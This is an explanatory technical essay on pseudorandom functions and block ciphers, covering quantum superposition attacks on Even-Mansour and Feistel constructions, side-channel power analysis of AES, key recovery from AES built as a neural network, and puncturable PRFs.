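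In Q2, the attacker can XOR the cipher with P:

f(x) = E(x) ⊕ P(x) = P(x ⊕ k₁) ⊕ P(x) ⊕ k₂

Replacing x with x ⊕ k₁ only swaps the two P terms, so f(x ⊕ k₁) = f(x), which means k₁ is a period of f. An ordinary querier must find two inputs with the same value of f, which again takes about 2^(n/2) queries. In 2012, Hidenori Kuwakado and Masakatu Morii showed that Simon's algorithm, a forerunner of Shor's, finds the period with about n superposition queries.

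### One linear equation per run

Take n = 3, and let P send the numbers 0 to 7 to 5, 2, 3, 6, 7, 4, 0 and 1. With k₁ = 010 and k₂ = 110, f has the following values:

| x | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 000 | 010 | 000 | 010 | 001 | 011 | 001 | 011 |

Each run of Simon's algorithm has five steps:

1. Put the input register into an equal superposition of all x.
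2. Compute f, which takes one superposition query to the cipher and one evaluation of P.
3. Measure the output register. If the result is 001, only the inputs 100 and 110 remain. In general, some z and z ⊕ k₁ remain, with equal amplitudes.
4. Apply a Hadamard gate to each input qubit. This turns z into a superposition of all strings y, with a minus sign wherever y · z = 1. Here y · z is the XOR of the bits of z at the positions where y has a 1.
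5. Measure the input register.

Measuring the inputs right after step 3 would give only one of z and z ⊕ k₁, which reveals nothing about k₁. After step 4, both strings contribute to the amplitude of every y. Their contributions have the same sign if y · k₁ = 0 and cancel if y · k₁ = 1. The final measurement therefore returns a random y with y · k₁ = 0, a linear equation in the bits of k₁.

In the example, y is 000, 001, 100 or 101. The result 001 means the last bit of k₁ is 0, and 100 means the first bit is 0, so a nonzero k₁ must be 010. For an n-bit k₁, n − 1 independent equations are enough. If f has no collisions besides those from its period, n + r runs find k₁ with probability at least 1 − 2^−r, so 138 runs find a 128-bit k₁ more than 99.9 per cent of the time. One ordinary query then gives k₂ = E(x) ⊕ P(x ⊕ k₁).

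For a random P, f has some other collisions by chance. Kaplan and colleagues proved that about 6n queries still suffice unless some other shift t leaves f unchanged on more than half of all inputs. Such a shift would make the cipher weak anyway, because E(x) ⊕ E(x ⊕ t) would equal P(x) ⊕ P(x ⊕ t) more than half the time, and an attacker could check this with two ordinary queries.

### Three-bit and four-bit keys on an IBM processor

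The three-bit example comes from *Simon's Algorithm for the Even-Mansour Cipher on Quantum Hardware* (Köhler, Murauer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran the attack on IBM's ibm_miami processor, using six qubits for three-bit strings and eight for four-bit strings. They repeated each experiment five times with 100,000 runs and recovered both keys every time.

In the three-bit case, 82 per cent of the measured strings satisfied the equation y · k₁ = 0. An error-free machine would have reached 100 per cent, and pure noise 50. Each of the four correct strings appeared about 20,000 times and each wrong one about 4,500 times, so the key was easy to identify.

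The experiment stopped at four bits because the program that translates P into a quantum circuit ran out of memory at five bits, on a classical computer with 3.9 terabytes. The attack has no practical use at these sizes, since a three-bit k₁ has only eight possible values. The experimenters also had to build the cipher and its secret keys into their own quantum circuit, and Köhler and colleagues call this kind of access unrealistic in practice.

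### Feistel networks and message tags

Three Feistel rounds have a hidden period too. In the earlier notation, the left half of the output is S = R ⊕ f₂(L ⊕ f₁(R)). The attacker fixes two right halves, R₀ and R₁, and considers

g(b, L) = S ⊕ R_b = f₂(L ⊕ f₁(R_b))

where the bit b selects the right half. Changing b and adding s = f₁(R₀) ⊕ f₁(R₁) to L leaves g unchanged, so g has the period (1, s). Simon's algorithm finds it with a number of forward queries proportional to the block length. For a random permutation, the equations almost certainly have no solution except zero, so the attacker can tell the two apart. The other half of the output, T, does not get in the way. The attacker prepares the register that receives T in an equal superposition of all strings, which XORing T leaves unchanged.

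Kuwakado and Morii published a quantum attack on the three-round Feistel cipher in 2010. Luby and Rackoff's theorems for three and four rounds still hold, but they cover only classical queries. In 2019, Gembu Ito and colleagues found a quantum attack on four rounds that uses both forward and inverse queries.

CBC-MAC, a standard way of computing message tags with a block cipher, has almost the same structure as g. In one version, the tag of a two-block message is E′(E(m₂ ⊕ E(m₁))), where E and E′ are the cipher under two keys. The attacker fixes two first blocks, α₀ and α₁, and uses Simon's algorithm to find s = E(α₀) ⊕ E(α₁). Any tag for the message (α₀, m) is then also valid for (α₁, m ⊕ s). Kaplan and colleagues used similar attacks to break the tags of GCM and several other modes in Q2. Counter mode, which only encrypts, remains secure in Q2 if the underlying function does.

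### The tree under superposition queries

The security proof for the Goldreich–Goldwasser–Micali tree relies on q ordinary queries reaching at most q nodes at each level. One superposition query can reach every node at a level, which brings back the exponential factor that the proof was meant to avoid. In his blog post *Wanted*, Aaronson wrote that he had always assumed the theorem would obviously carry over to quantum attackers, until he needed it for a paper and realised he had no idea why it was true.

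Zhandry's *How to Construct Quantum Random Functions* (2012) proved that the tree remains secure against superposition queries. The tester in the new proof has only r strings and assigns one at random to each node at the level under test. Many nodes then share a string, but the querier can exploit this only by detecting the repetitions, and with q superposition queries its advantage in doing so is at most about q³/r. Replacing the r strings one at a time adds rε to the bound on the querier's advantage, where ε is defined as in the original proof.

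With the best choice of r, the loss per level is on the order of √(q³ε), compared with qε for ordinary queries. In the earlier example of a trillion queries to a tree with 128 levels, the quantum bound exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. Ignoring constant factors, matching the ordinary bound of 2^−53 would require ε = 2^−240 instead of 2^−100, so the generator would need much longer seeds.

Some PRFs are secure in Q1 but not in Q2. Zhandry gives the example of F(K, x mod a), where F is a good PRF and the secret number a is part of the key. If a is large enough, a Q1 attacker will almost never pick two inputs that differ by a multiple of a. A Q2 attacker can find a efficiently with a quantum period-finding algorithm. Zhandry also proves that the lattice function of Banerjee, Peikert and Rosen is secure in Q2 if LWE is hard for quantum computers.

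### Permutations, and a Feistel network with seven rounds

*A Note on Quantum-Secure PRPs* (Zhandry, 2016) showed how to build a quantum-secure permutation from any one-way function that resists quantum computers, without analysing Feistel networks. Designers of format-preserving encryption had already found ways to turn a random function into a permutation that looks random even to someone who queries every input. Superposition queries can't reveal anything more, because anyone with the complete table of outputs can compute the answers to them. Replacing the random function with a quantum-secure PRF, such as the tree, completes the construction.

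In 2019, Akinori Hosoyamada and Tetsu Iwata published a proof that four-round Feistel networks are secure against forward superposition queries. In 2024, other researchers found an error in the proof and were able to prove security only against attackers who fix all their queries in advance.

Such proofs are difficult because the referee can't simply keep a list of past queries. Writing down a query would disturb the superposition, and the querier could notice. Zhandry solved this for random functions by having the referee hold a superposition of short lists, each with at most one entry per query. The method relies on the outputs being independent, which a permutation's outputs are not, since all but one of them determine the last.

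*Compressed Permutation Oracles* (Carolan, 2025) extended the method to permutations. The proof places a three-round Feistel network with random round functions between two random permutations. The result is still a perfectly random permutation, but the referee can keep a list for each of the three round functions, whose outputs are independent. Each input-output pair of the whole permutation corresponds to a chain of three entries, one in each list. Attacks on three-round Feistel networks choose inputs that make two chains overlap, and the outer permutations prevent the querier from doing this.

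Two Feistel rounds on each side scramble the inputs and outputs well enough to replace the outer permutations. Carolan proved that the resulting 2 + 3 + 2 = 7 rounds form a strong quantum-secure PRP. On a domain of N values, the attacker's advantage after q queries in either direction is at most on the order of q³/N^(1/4). An attacker needs at least about N^(1/12) queries, which is only about 1,600 for 128-bit blocks. Carolan doesn't think this bound is tight, and nobody has published an attack that comes close to it. The theorem doesn't settle whether five or six rounds would be enough against attackers who can query in both directions.

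A year later, Carolan and Majenz (2026) analysed the permutation lists directly in *Compressed Permutation Oracles Revisited*. They showed that a querier needs on the order of N^(1/2) queries to notice that the referee is using lists, and that this bound is the best possible. For 128-bit blocks, the result raises the limit from about 1,600 queries to 2^64. The figure for seven Feistel rounds does not improve, because Carolan's comparison of the network with the lists has its own loss, as large as the one in the earlier bound.

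### Telling a permutation from a function

Superposition queries also lower the birthday bound. A quantum algorithm can find a repeated output of a random n-bit function with about 2^(n/3) queries, so a cipher with 128-bit blocks can be distinguished from a random function after about 2^43 queries, instead of 2^64.

XORing two ciphers with independent keys solves this problem in Q2 as well. Choi, Hhan and Jang (2026), in *Quantum Security of XOR of Permutations via Fourier Analysis*, proved that the advantage against two XORed random permutations is at most on the order of the smallest of

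q³/2^(2n), q^1.5/2^(1.5n) and 2^(−n/2)

for up to 2^n/57,774 queries. For n = 128, this means that even 2^112 queries give an advantage of only about 2^−64, ignoring constant factors.

Their proof uses the fact that, after q superposition queries, the probability that the querier outputs "keyed" is a sum of terms that each depend on the function's outputs at no more than 2q inputs. It is therefore enough to study small groups of outputs. The most important difference from a random function is in pairs, since two outputs of the XORed permutations agree with probability 1/(2^n − 1) instead of 1/2^n. Choi and colleagues obtained the first proof of the q³ bound for these pairs in conversations with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro.

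### A second round of Even–Mansour

Until September 2026, it was possible that alternating secret keys with public permutations would fail in Q2 however many rounds a cipher had. Alagic, Carolan and colleagues (2026), in *On The Simplest Quantum-Secure Block Cipher*, proved that two rounds are enough:

E(x) = P₂(P₁(x ⊕ k₁) ⊕ k₂) ⊕ k₃

The attacker has unlimited computing time and may query the cipher and both public permutations in superposition, in both directions. With q queries, its advantage in distinguishing the cipher from a random permutation is at most on the order of √(q³/2^n) + q/2^(n/2). For 128-bit blocks, this bound is about 2^−16 after 2^32 queries and becomes trivial near 2^43 queries.

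The best known attacks need about 2^(n/2) queries. One of them guesses k₃ with Grover's algorithm, which searches M possibilities in about √M steps. With the right guess, the attacker can undo the last key addition and P₂, which leaves a one-round cipher that Simon's algorithm can break.

The two rounds have to differ. If they use the same permutation P and all three keys equal k, then expanding both sides shows that

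P(E(x)) = E(P(x ⊕ k)) ⊕ k

The attacker defines h(0, x) = P(E(x)) ⊕ x and h(1, x) = E(P(x)) ⊕ x. Since h(0, x) = h(1, x ⊕ k), h has the period (1, k). Simon's algorithm therefore finds the key with about n queries. Kaplan and colleagues showed that the same attack works for any number of identical rounds.

Alagic and colleagues also proved that no cipher is secure in this sense if it calls a public permutation only once. Their distinguisher queries P and the cipher on equal superpositions of all inputs, repeating this roughly in proportion to the key length. With unlimited computing time, it can then test whether any key is consistent with the resulting states. The superpositions contain every matching pair of answers from P and an Even–Mansour cipher, whereas a few ordinary queries would almost never produce one.

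The theorem requires the cipher to be a permutation on a large domain, and it doesn't guarantee an efficient attack. For example, a designer could apply a quantum-secure PRP to the input before calling P, and an attacker would have to search for the PRP's key. The positive result does not prove that AES is secure in Q2, because it assumes random public permutations, and a single AES round is far from random.

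### Ordinary answers to a quantum attacker

A disk-encryption chip or web server keeps its key in ordinary memory and takes ordinary strings as input, so the Q2 attacks don't apply to it. Alagic and colleagues make this point about XTS-AES, a disk-encryption standard related to the Even–Mansour cipher.

Q2 security matters for protocols that deliberately run a cipher on a quantum computer, such as quantum money schemes. *OQRAM* (2026), a protocol for hiding a client's queries to a quantum memory, proposes the seven-round Feistel network for this purpose. Kaplan and colleagues add that Q2 security also matters when an attacker has a scrambled version of the encryption program and can run it on a quantum computer. They also warn that future quantum devices that reliably measure every incoming query may be hard to build.

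In Q1, Simon's algorithm is still useful against the Even–Mansour cipher. Bonnetain and colleagues split k₁ into its first n/3 bits and its last 2n/3 bits. The attacker collects ordinary encryptions of all 2^(n/3) inputs y‖0…0, which consist of n/3 free bits followed by zeros, and loads them into a superposition. For a guess k′ at the last 2n/3 bits of k₁, it considers

E(y‖0…0) ⊕ P(y‖k′)

If the guess is right, this function of y has the first n/3 bits of k₁ as its period. The attacker tests for a period with Simon's algorithm, then runs the test backwards to restore the superposition for the next guess. Grover's algorithm searches the 2^(2n/3) guesses in about 2^(n/3) steps. The method is called the offline Simon's algorithm because all the queries come before the search.

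The table compares it with other attacks on the one-round cipher, omitting constant factors.

| Attack | Model | Queries to the cipher | Time | Qubits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon's algorithm | Q2 | n | n³ | n |
| Kuwakado and Morii | Q1 | 2^(n/3) | 2^(n/3) | 2^(n/3) |
| Hosoyamada and Sasaki | Q1 | 2^(3n/7) | 2^(3n/7) | n |
| Offline Simon's algorithm | Q1 | 2^(n/3) | n³ · 2^(n/3) | n² |

For n = 128, the offline attack needs about seven trillion encryptions, or 112 terabytes of data, and about 2^64 steps. With the same data, a classical attacker would have to evaluate P about 2^85 times. No Q1 attack can use far fewer queries, since the one-round cipher is provably secure in that model up to about 2^(n/3) queries.

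The offline attack doesn't work on AES, which has many different rounds. Grover's algorithm could find an AES-128 key with about 2^64 evaluations of the cipher, or 2^84 quantum operations in total. Cryptographers usually recommend doubling the key length to compensate, but this can fail for ciphers with more structure. Köhler and colleagues cite an offline attack on 2XOR, a method for lengthening a block cipher's key, that needs only about T steps where the best classical attack needs T^2.5.

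## AES on a chip and in a neural network: interfaces that reveal more than the intended outputs

Even if a disk-encryption chip is safe from superposition queries, an attacker can measure how much current it draws and how long it takes to reply. The claim that AES is a pseudorandom permutation applies only to attackers who see its outputs and not these measurements. Nobody can distinguish full AES from a random permutation in practice by its outputs alone, but attackers have extracted keys from unprotected AES chips by measuring a few thousand encryptions.

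Cryptographers call such unintended outputs side channels, and some are easy to read. A chip that decrypts with RSA often goes through the bits of a secret exponent one by one, squaring a number for every bit and also multiplying if the bit is 1. Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues (2011), in *Introduction to differential power analysis*, show a recording in which the multiplications draw more power than the squarings, so an observer can read the key directly from it.

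AES software can leak its key through timing because it often looks up S-box values in memory, and recently used values arrive sooner. In 2005, Daniel Bernstein recovered a full AES key from a network server's response times. Many processors now have AES instructions that take the same time for all data, but their power consumption can still vary with the data.

### Guessing one key byte at a time

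Most leaks are too faint to see in a single recording. Kocher, Jaffe and Benjamin Jun showed how to find them by averaging in *Differential Power Analysis* (1999). Against AES-128, the attack works as follows:

1. Record the chip's power consumption during many encryptions of known, random plaintexts. Each recording is called a trace.
2. Guess the first byte of the key, k.
3. For each plaintext, compute S(x ⊕ k), where x is the first plaintext byte and S is the S-box, and note the last bit of the result.
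4. Sort the traces into two groups according to that bit, average each group, and subtract one average from the other.
5. Do the same for all 256 values of k and keep the one that gives the largest spike.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the other 15 key bytes, using the same traces.

If the guess is right, the chip computed the predicted bit. On the smart card that Kocher and colleagues measured, the power reading at that moment averaged 116.9 units when the bit was 1 and 121.9 when it was 0. Individual readings varied by about 10 units around these averages, so one trace reveals little about the bit. But with 4,000 traces, the 5-unit difference is about 15 times its standard error. A wrong guess predicts the bit correctly only about half the time, so its two averages are nearly equal.

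Recovering the whole key takes 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses instead of 2^128. The attacker can test each byte separately because the traces include the moment just after the first S-boxes, before MixColumns combines the bytes. The attack in effect targets only a fraction of one round, so the other nine rounds offer no protection.

The attacker doesn't have to choose or even know the plaintexts. With ciphertexts alone, the same method finds the last round key, which reveals the main key. Kocher and colleagues used it on a programmable chip (FPGA) that encrypted one megabyte of data. The attack took 125 seconds, including the encryption.

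In *Correlation Power Analysis with a Leakage Model*, Brier, Clavier and Olivier use more of the information in each trace. They predict how many bits flip when the chip replaces one value with another, and choose the key guess whose predictions correlate best with the measured power. This also helps rule out plausible wrong guesses, such as one for a DES S-box that predicts a certain output bit correctly for 56 of the 64 possible inputs. Using detailed knowledge of the software, they found a full DES round key from 40 traces of an 8-bit chip.

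As with a linear distinguisher, the attacker needs several times 1/c² traces, where c is the correlation between prediction and measurement. If the correlation is 1 per cent, the attacker needs tens of thousands of traces.

### From a few thousand traces to a million

More complex processors do more unrelated work at the same time, which weakens the correlation. Tavva and Carlson (2026), in *Power Side-Channel Evaluation using Multi-FPGA Systems*, measured this with processor designs emulated on FPGAs. They also moved the circuits that correlated most with the key onto a separate FPGA. Measuring only that FPGA reduced the number of traces needed.

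Designers can add countermeasures such as masking, which splits each secret value into random shares that XOR to that value. The chip computes with the shares separately. Ideally, no single share is correlated with the secret, so an attacker has to combine information about several shares, each with its own noise.

Raspberry Pi used masking to protect AES-256 on its RP2350 microcontroller, and in July 2025 it challenged the public to extract the key. The challenge remained unsolved for more than a year. *Side-Channel Analysis of the RP2350 Challenge 2* (Tattikota and Immler, 2026) then described an attack that identified every key byte.

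| Target | Traces needed |
|---|---|
| AES-128 on simpler processors, earlier work cited by Tavva and Carlson | under 10,000 |
| AES-128 on one complex core (Tavva and Carlson) | 49,000, or 12,000 with the circuits separated |
| AES-128 on four complex cores (Tavva and Carlson) | 111,000, or 66,000 with the circuits separated |
| Masked AES-256 on the RP2350 (Tattikota and Immler) | about 1.1 million (median per key byte) |

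Recording 1.1 million traces at 59 a second takes about five hours. Tattikota and Immler first ran a test that needs no guess about the key. They recorded 1.5 million traces with a fixed plaintext and 1.5 million with random ones, looked for points where the two sets differed by more than 4.5 standard errors, and found leaks immediately.

One likely reason is that Raspberry Pi's designers had saved work by using the same third share for every byte of the cipher's state, so the shares were not fully independent. The chip also performed the S-box lookups in random order, but the attack got around this by combining the part of the trace where the chip appeared to generate the order with the part where it did the lookups.

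An attack can succeed without finding every byte of the key. *SleepWalk* (2025) describes one that recovered 10 of the 16 bytes of the last round key, leaving 2^48 possibilities to search. A failed attack also doesn't prove that a chip is safe. In *Backing the Wrong Horse* (2025), an attack found one byte of an unprotected AES key with about 3,000 traces, but failed with 46,000 after the designers added a circuit to disguise one bit. That failure is weak evidence of what a better attack or a million traces would find.

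### Limiting what each secret can leak

All these attacks collect many traces that depend on the same secret. In their 1999 paper, Kocher and colleagues therefore suggested changing keys frequently and designing cryptography to tolerate a stated rate of leakage. Later definitions made this tolerance precise. In *Leakage-Resilient Pseudorandom Functions and Side-Channel Attacks on Feistel Networks*, Dodis and Pietrzak call a scheme leakage-resilient if it stays secure when an attacker learns a bounded amount of arbitrary information each time the scheme runs.

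In a typical model, after each step of the computation, the attacker receives the ordinary output and also f(s), where s is the secret data used in that step and f is any function with at most λ bits of output. For example, f could return the number of ones in the key. This covers power, timing and every other side channel, as long as they reveal no more than λ bits per step.

The Goldreich–Goldwasser–Micali tree suits this model because it uses each secret in only a few ways. If AES serves as the generator, a node with key k has two children, AES(k, p₀) and AES(k, p₁), where p₀ and p₁ are fixed public blocks. The chip therefore encrypts only two different blocks under any one key, however many inputs the querier chooses. Differential power analysis needs many different blocks to separate the right key byte from the wrong ones.

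With this protection, a 128-bit input takes 128 AES calls instead of one. Wider branching, where each step handles m bits of the input, shortens the path, but the chip then encrypts 2^m different blocks under each key. Setting m = 4 gives 32 calls and 16 blocks per key, while m = 8 gives 16 calls and 256 blocks, which can be enough for an ordinary power attack.

### Where the proofs and the engineering disagree

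The proofs have to restrict the attacker because every evaluation of the tree starts from the same root key. An attacker who could choose a new leakage function f each time could learn a different bit of that key with each evaluation and have all of it after 128. If f is fixed, the root step leaks at most two different λ-bit values, however many times the tree is evaluated. Cryptographers have proved that a slightly modified tree is leakage-resilient if the attacker fixes both f and the inputs in advance.

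Feistel networks need similar restrictions. Three rounds with leakage-resilient PRFs give a leakage-resilient permutation if the attacker fixes the inputs in advance. Dodis and Pietrzak showed that if the inputs can depend on earlier answers, the number of rounds has to grow faster than the logarithm of the block length. Luby and Rackoff showed that without leakage, three rounds are enough even for adaptive forward queries.

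Real leakage is noisy, so an attacker can learn more by running the chip on the same input a thousand times and averaging the traces. Medwed, Standaert and Joux (2012), in *Towards Super-Exponential Side-Channel Security with Efficient Leakage-Resilient PRFs*, report that attacks using a profile of how an 8-bit chip leaks often found a key byte from only two different blocks.

A rough calculation shows why two blocks can be enough. Suppose that averaging reveals exactly how many bits are 1 in each S-box output. This number carries about 2.5 bits of information, so two blocks reveal about five of the eight bits in each key byte. About 47 bits of the whole key remain unknown, few enough to find by exhaustive search.

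Medwed and colleagues' own design uses m = 8 and hardware that computes all 16 S-boxes in parallel. All 16 bytes are equal in each of the 256 blocks, so an attacker's predictions are the same for every key byte. The attacker can therefore at best learn from the traces which 16 values occur in the key, but not their order. An evaluation takes 17 AES calls, including a final step that protects the output.

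There are 16!, or about 2^44, possible orders. In *Unknown-Input Attacks in the Parallel Setting*, Medwed, Standaert and colleagues later called this insufficient and noted that attacks on later steps of AES might separate the bytes again. Their improved design first derives a set of secret blocks from the key and uses those in the tree. The attacker then knows neither input to the S-box, so can't make the predictions an ordinary power attack needs.

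Medwed and colleagues tested this design against specific attacks but did not prove it secure. They claim only that it protects the key, because a leaking device can hardly pass the original distinguishing test. A chip's power consumption reflects the string it outputs, so a distinguisher could compare the power trace with the answer it received. If the answer were a random string from the referee, the two wouldn't match. A proof of indistinguishability therefore has to exclude some of this leakage by assumption.

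NXP's NTAG 424 DNA, a chip for authenticating goods, offers a mode that uses this idea, with 16 secret blocks and four input bits per step. ISAP, a finalist in NIST's competition for lightweight ciphers, also uses it, deriving its session keys by absorbing the input one bit at a time. NIST chose another finalist, Ascon, as the standard.

### AES as a neural network

An implementation can accept extra inputs as well as produce extra outputs through side channels. The definition of a PRF on 128-bit strings covers only queries made of zeros and ones, but a neural network that implements one takes real numbers, so it also returns an output for an input "bit" of 0.3 or −7.

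*Deep Neural Cryptography* (Gerault, Hambitzer et al., 2026) studies ciphers built as neural networks. Such a network could decrypt its own inputs or check that they come from an authorised user. Shamir, one of the researchers, said in a 2025 talk that networks trained on AES had always memorised their examples without learning to encrypt new inputs. Instead of training the network, the researchers set its weights by hand so that it computes AES exactly on binary inputs.

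The network uses the function ReLU(x), which equals x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. To XOR an input bit x with a key bit k, it computes

ReLU(x − k) + ReLU(k − x) = |x − k|

This is correct when both are 0 or 1. But suppose the attacker replaces an input bit of 0 with 0.01, and then with −0.01. If k = 0, the result is 0.01 both times, so the two ciphertexts are identical. If k = 1, the results are 0.99 and 1.01, and the ciphertexts usually differ. Each pair of queries therefore tests one key bit. The published code for *Deep Neural Cryptography* recovers all 128 bits with 512 pairs.

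An obvious defence is to force all inputs into the range from 0 to 1. This stops the attacker from using −0.01, but Shamir's slides on *Deep Neural Cryptography* describe another attack. The network computes each output bit of an S-box as a sum of 128 ReLU terms, one for each input byte that makes the bit 1. A tiny change to the input alters the output bit's value if it is 1, but not if it is 0, because then all the terms are off and stay off.

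All eight output bits are therefore stable only if the S-box outputs 00000000, which happens only for the input 01010010. The attacker tries the 256 values of a plaintext byte, nudging each one, until a nudge leaves the ciphertext unchanged. If this happens at 11000001, the key byte is 11000001 ⊕ 01010010 = 10010011. For all 16 key bytes, this takes 16 × 256 = 4,096 pairs of queries, the same as the number of guesses in the power attack.

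Gerault and colleagues recovered the key of full AES-128 in every trial, and the International Association for Cryptologic Research certified that their results are reproducible. Although the implementation includes all ten rounds, the attacker can isolate what happens in the first, as in the power attack.

Shamir also gives a simple problem for which real-valued queries provably help. The function ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1) is 0 on every binary input except 101. With n inputs instead of three, finding the special input takes on the order of 2^n binary queries, or 2^(n/2) superposition queries, but n real-valued queries are enough. The querier sets every input to 0.5 and then adds n to one of them at a time. The output is positive exactly when the special input has a 1 in that position.

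### A proof about real numbers, and a computer that rounds

Gerault and colleagues also designed a protection that they proved secure. It first applies a steeper function to each input:

STEP(x) = 3 · (ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3))

The network turns every input below 1/3 into 0 and every input above 2/3 into 1. A continuous function that does this must also take the values in between, so the network sets all outputs to zero when any input lies in the middle third. As the inputs move from the middle third toward 0 or 1, the network gradually scales the outputs up from zero.

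The proof shows that anyone with ordinary access to AES could work out every answer without the key. If an input lies in the middle third, the answer is zero. Otherwise, the answer depends only on the AES output for the rounded input and on the amount of fading, which the querier can calculate. Real-valued queries therefore reveal no more than binary queries do. In the researchers' benchmarks, the protection added 2.8 per cent to the running time for a single block and 0.3 per cent for 10,000 blocks at once.

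In *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography* (September 2026), Kim and Lee broke the protected version of AES-128 with 128 chosen queries. The proof assumes exact real numbers, but computers round. They found an input value that the protection fails to turn into a 0 or a 1. Such a value exists in all four number formats they tested, from 16 to 64 bits, so higher precision doesn't solve the problem.

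Rounding can have this effect when inputs are large. Around three million, 32-bit arithmetic can represent only multiples of 0.25, so for x = 3,000,000, the computer rounds x − 1/3 to 2,999,999.75 and x − 2/3 to 2,999,999.25. STEP(x) is then 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 instead of 1, and XORing it with a key bit gives 1.5 or 0.5.

Kim and Lee block their attack by forcing every input into the range from 0 to 1 before applying the step function. The original proof still holds with this change, but it is still an open question whether anyone can prove the whole construction secure in rounded arithmetic.

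Kim and Lee also extended the attack on unprotected networks to the second round key. The first round key is the whole key of AES-128 but only half the key of AES-256. *Assessing Geometric Security of AES Neural Realizations* (Kwangjo Kim, April 2026) had already reported recovering full AES-256 keys, but Kim and Lee describe the known attacks as reaching only the first round key. Their attack finds the second in about 2^39 queries, roughly half a billion times as many as the 1,024 that the published code needs for the first. It needs more because MixColumns has combined the bytes by the second round, so the attacker can no longer test each one separately through its own inputs.

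## Punctured keys: publishing most of a pseudorandom function

The key holder can deliberately publish some of the strings inside a Goldreich–Goldwasser–Micali tree, because each string reveals only the leaves below it. In AES, by contrast, a few internal values reveal the key, which is why the attacks on AES chips and networks work.

A constrained PRF is a PRF whose key holder can make further keys that each compute the function only on a chosen set of inputs. Chandran, Raghuraman and Vinayagamurthy (2014), in *Constrained Pseudorandom Functions*, credit three groups with introducing the idea independently in 2013 and 2014. Boneh and Waters (2013), in *Constrained Pseudorandom Functions and Their Applications*, named it and used it to let groups of people derive a shared key without exchanging messages. Kiayias, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2013), in *Delegatable Pseudorandom Functions and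 Applications*, wanted to let an untrusted server compute all the outputs that a policy allows, while sending it less data than the outputs themselves. Boyle, Goldwasser and Ivan, in *Functional Signatures and Pseudorandom Functions*, suggested giving each participant in a protocol a key for the inputs that begin with that participant's name. The outputs then serve as coin tosses that the participant can't choose.

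In Boneh and Waters' security game, the attacker can request individual outputs of the function and keys for several sets of inputs. It then picks an input that none of these requests covers and tries to distinguish the function's output there from a random string. Security requires that combining keys doesn't help the attacker do this.

The tree works well for any set of inputs that share their opening bits, because those inputs are the leaves below a single node. It works badly for other patterns, such as the 128-bit inputs that start with 00 and end with 11. There are 2^124 of these, and no two are neighbouring leaves, so a key for this set would need 2^124 separate strings. But the tree works very well for the set of all inputs except one.

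### Removing one leaf

A punctured key computes the function at every input except one. In the earlier tree with three levels, the path to the output at 101 runs from the key K through a = G₁(K) and b = G₀(a). To remove this output, the key holder publishes the sibling of each node along the path:

| Node | String | Outputs it gives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | G₀(K) | 000, 001, 010, 011 |
| 11 | G₁(a) | 110, 111 |
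| 100 | G₀(b) | 100 |

These three strings give the seven other outputs. A tree for 128-bit inputs has 128 siblings along each path, so with 128-bit strings the punctured key is 2,048 bytes long and can be used to compute 2^128 − 1 outputs. Anyone holding the key can tell which input is missing, but the output there still looks random to them.

The proof replaces strings along the path from the top down:

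- K is random and unpublished, so the two halves of G(K) look like independent random strings. The key holder publishes one half at node 0, and the other half, a, stays hidden.
- Now a is a random hidden seed, so the halves of G(a) also look random. The key holder publishes the half at node 11 and keeps b hidden.
- The same argument applies to G(b), whose halves are the published string at 100 and the missing output at 101.

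After these three replacements, the missing output is a random string unrelated to anything published. Each replacement adds at most ε to a distinguisher's advantage, where ε is defined as in the original proof for the tree. In the security definition, the distinguisher sees the real punctured key with either the true output or a random string, so the proof must also undo the replacements, which doubles the bound. For n-bit inputs, Bogdanov and Rosen give the bound 2nε, which is 2^−92 when n = 128 and ε = 2^−100.

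The bound for a trillion queries to the same tree was only 2^−53, because that proof replaces up to a trillion strings at each level. Here the missing input is fixed before anyone draws the key, so the proof follows a single path. If the attacker can choose the missing input after seeing other outputs, the simplest proof relies on guessing it in advance, which increases the bound by a factor of 2^128. A bound of 2^−53 would then require ε = 2^−189. Boneh and Waters left open the problem of building constrained PRFs whose proofs avoid such a loss.

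Someone with a punctured key can compute the function at every input except one without querying it. Bogdanov and Rosen use this to show that any function with a secure puncturing is also a PRF, though the security bound weakens by a factor equal to the number of queries. The converse may fail, because an ordinary distinguisher sees only the function's outputs, while the holder of a punctured key has code that computes nearly the whole function. Nobody has a practical way to puncture an AES key, for example, except by using AES as the generator in a tree.

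### Deleting keys one at a time

TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects web traffic, lets a returning browser send encrypted data in its first message. To decrypt that data, the server needs a secret from the earlier visit. The server can store a secret for every browser, which takes a lot of memory, or it can encrypt each secret under one long-lived key and give the result to the browser as a ticket. But then anyone who steals the long-lived key can decrypt every ticket and any recorded first messages.

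With a puncturable PRF, the server encrypts ticket number i under F(K, i). When the browser returns the ticket, the server decrypts it, punctures the key at i and erases the old key. A thief who breaks in afterwards can't decrypt that ticket. An eavesdropper who resends the browser's message also fails, because the server can no longer decrypt the ticket itself.

Suppose the tree has room for 2^20 tickets, or about a million, and each string is 16 bytes long. A list of all the ticket keys would take 16.8 MB. The server starts with one string, or 16 bytes, and the first puncture leaves it with 20 strings, or 320 bytes. Each later puncture replaces one stored string with the siblings along the path from that string down to the punctured ticket.

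If the tickets come back in order, the server never needs more than 20 strings. If 1,024 used tickets are spread evenly over the tree, it needs 10,240 strings, or 164 kB. In the worst case, every second ticket has come back and the server stores 8.4 MB, half the size of the full list.

### A punctured key inside a published program

Puncturing also lets cryptographers prove that a secret inside a published program can stay hidden. An indistinguishability obfuscator is an efficient algorithm that rewrites a program without changing its outputs. If two equally long programs have the same outputs, nobody can efficiently tell which of them the obfuscator rewrote.

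Amit Sahai and Brent Waters used such an obfuscator to turn encryption with a shared secret key into public-key encryption, where anyone can encrypt but only the key holder can decrypt. They publish an obfuscated program that contains the key K. Given a message m and a random string r, the program outputs

G(r) and F(K, G(r)) ⊕ m

where G doubles the length of its input. The key holder decrypts by computing F at the first part and XORing the result with the second.

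The security proof considers one encrypted message and writes y for G(r):

1. Replace y with a random string of the same length. The generator's security hides the change.
2. The new y is almost certainly not an output of G, since at most one string in 2^n is, where n is the length of r. The published program therefore never computes F at y.
3. Replace K inside the program with a key punctured at y. The program's outputs stay the same, so the obfuscator hides the change.
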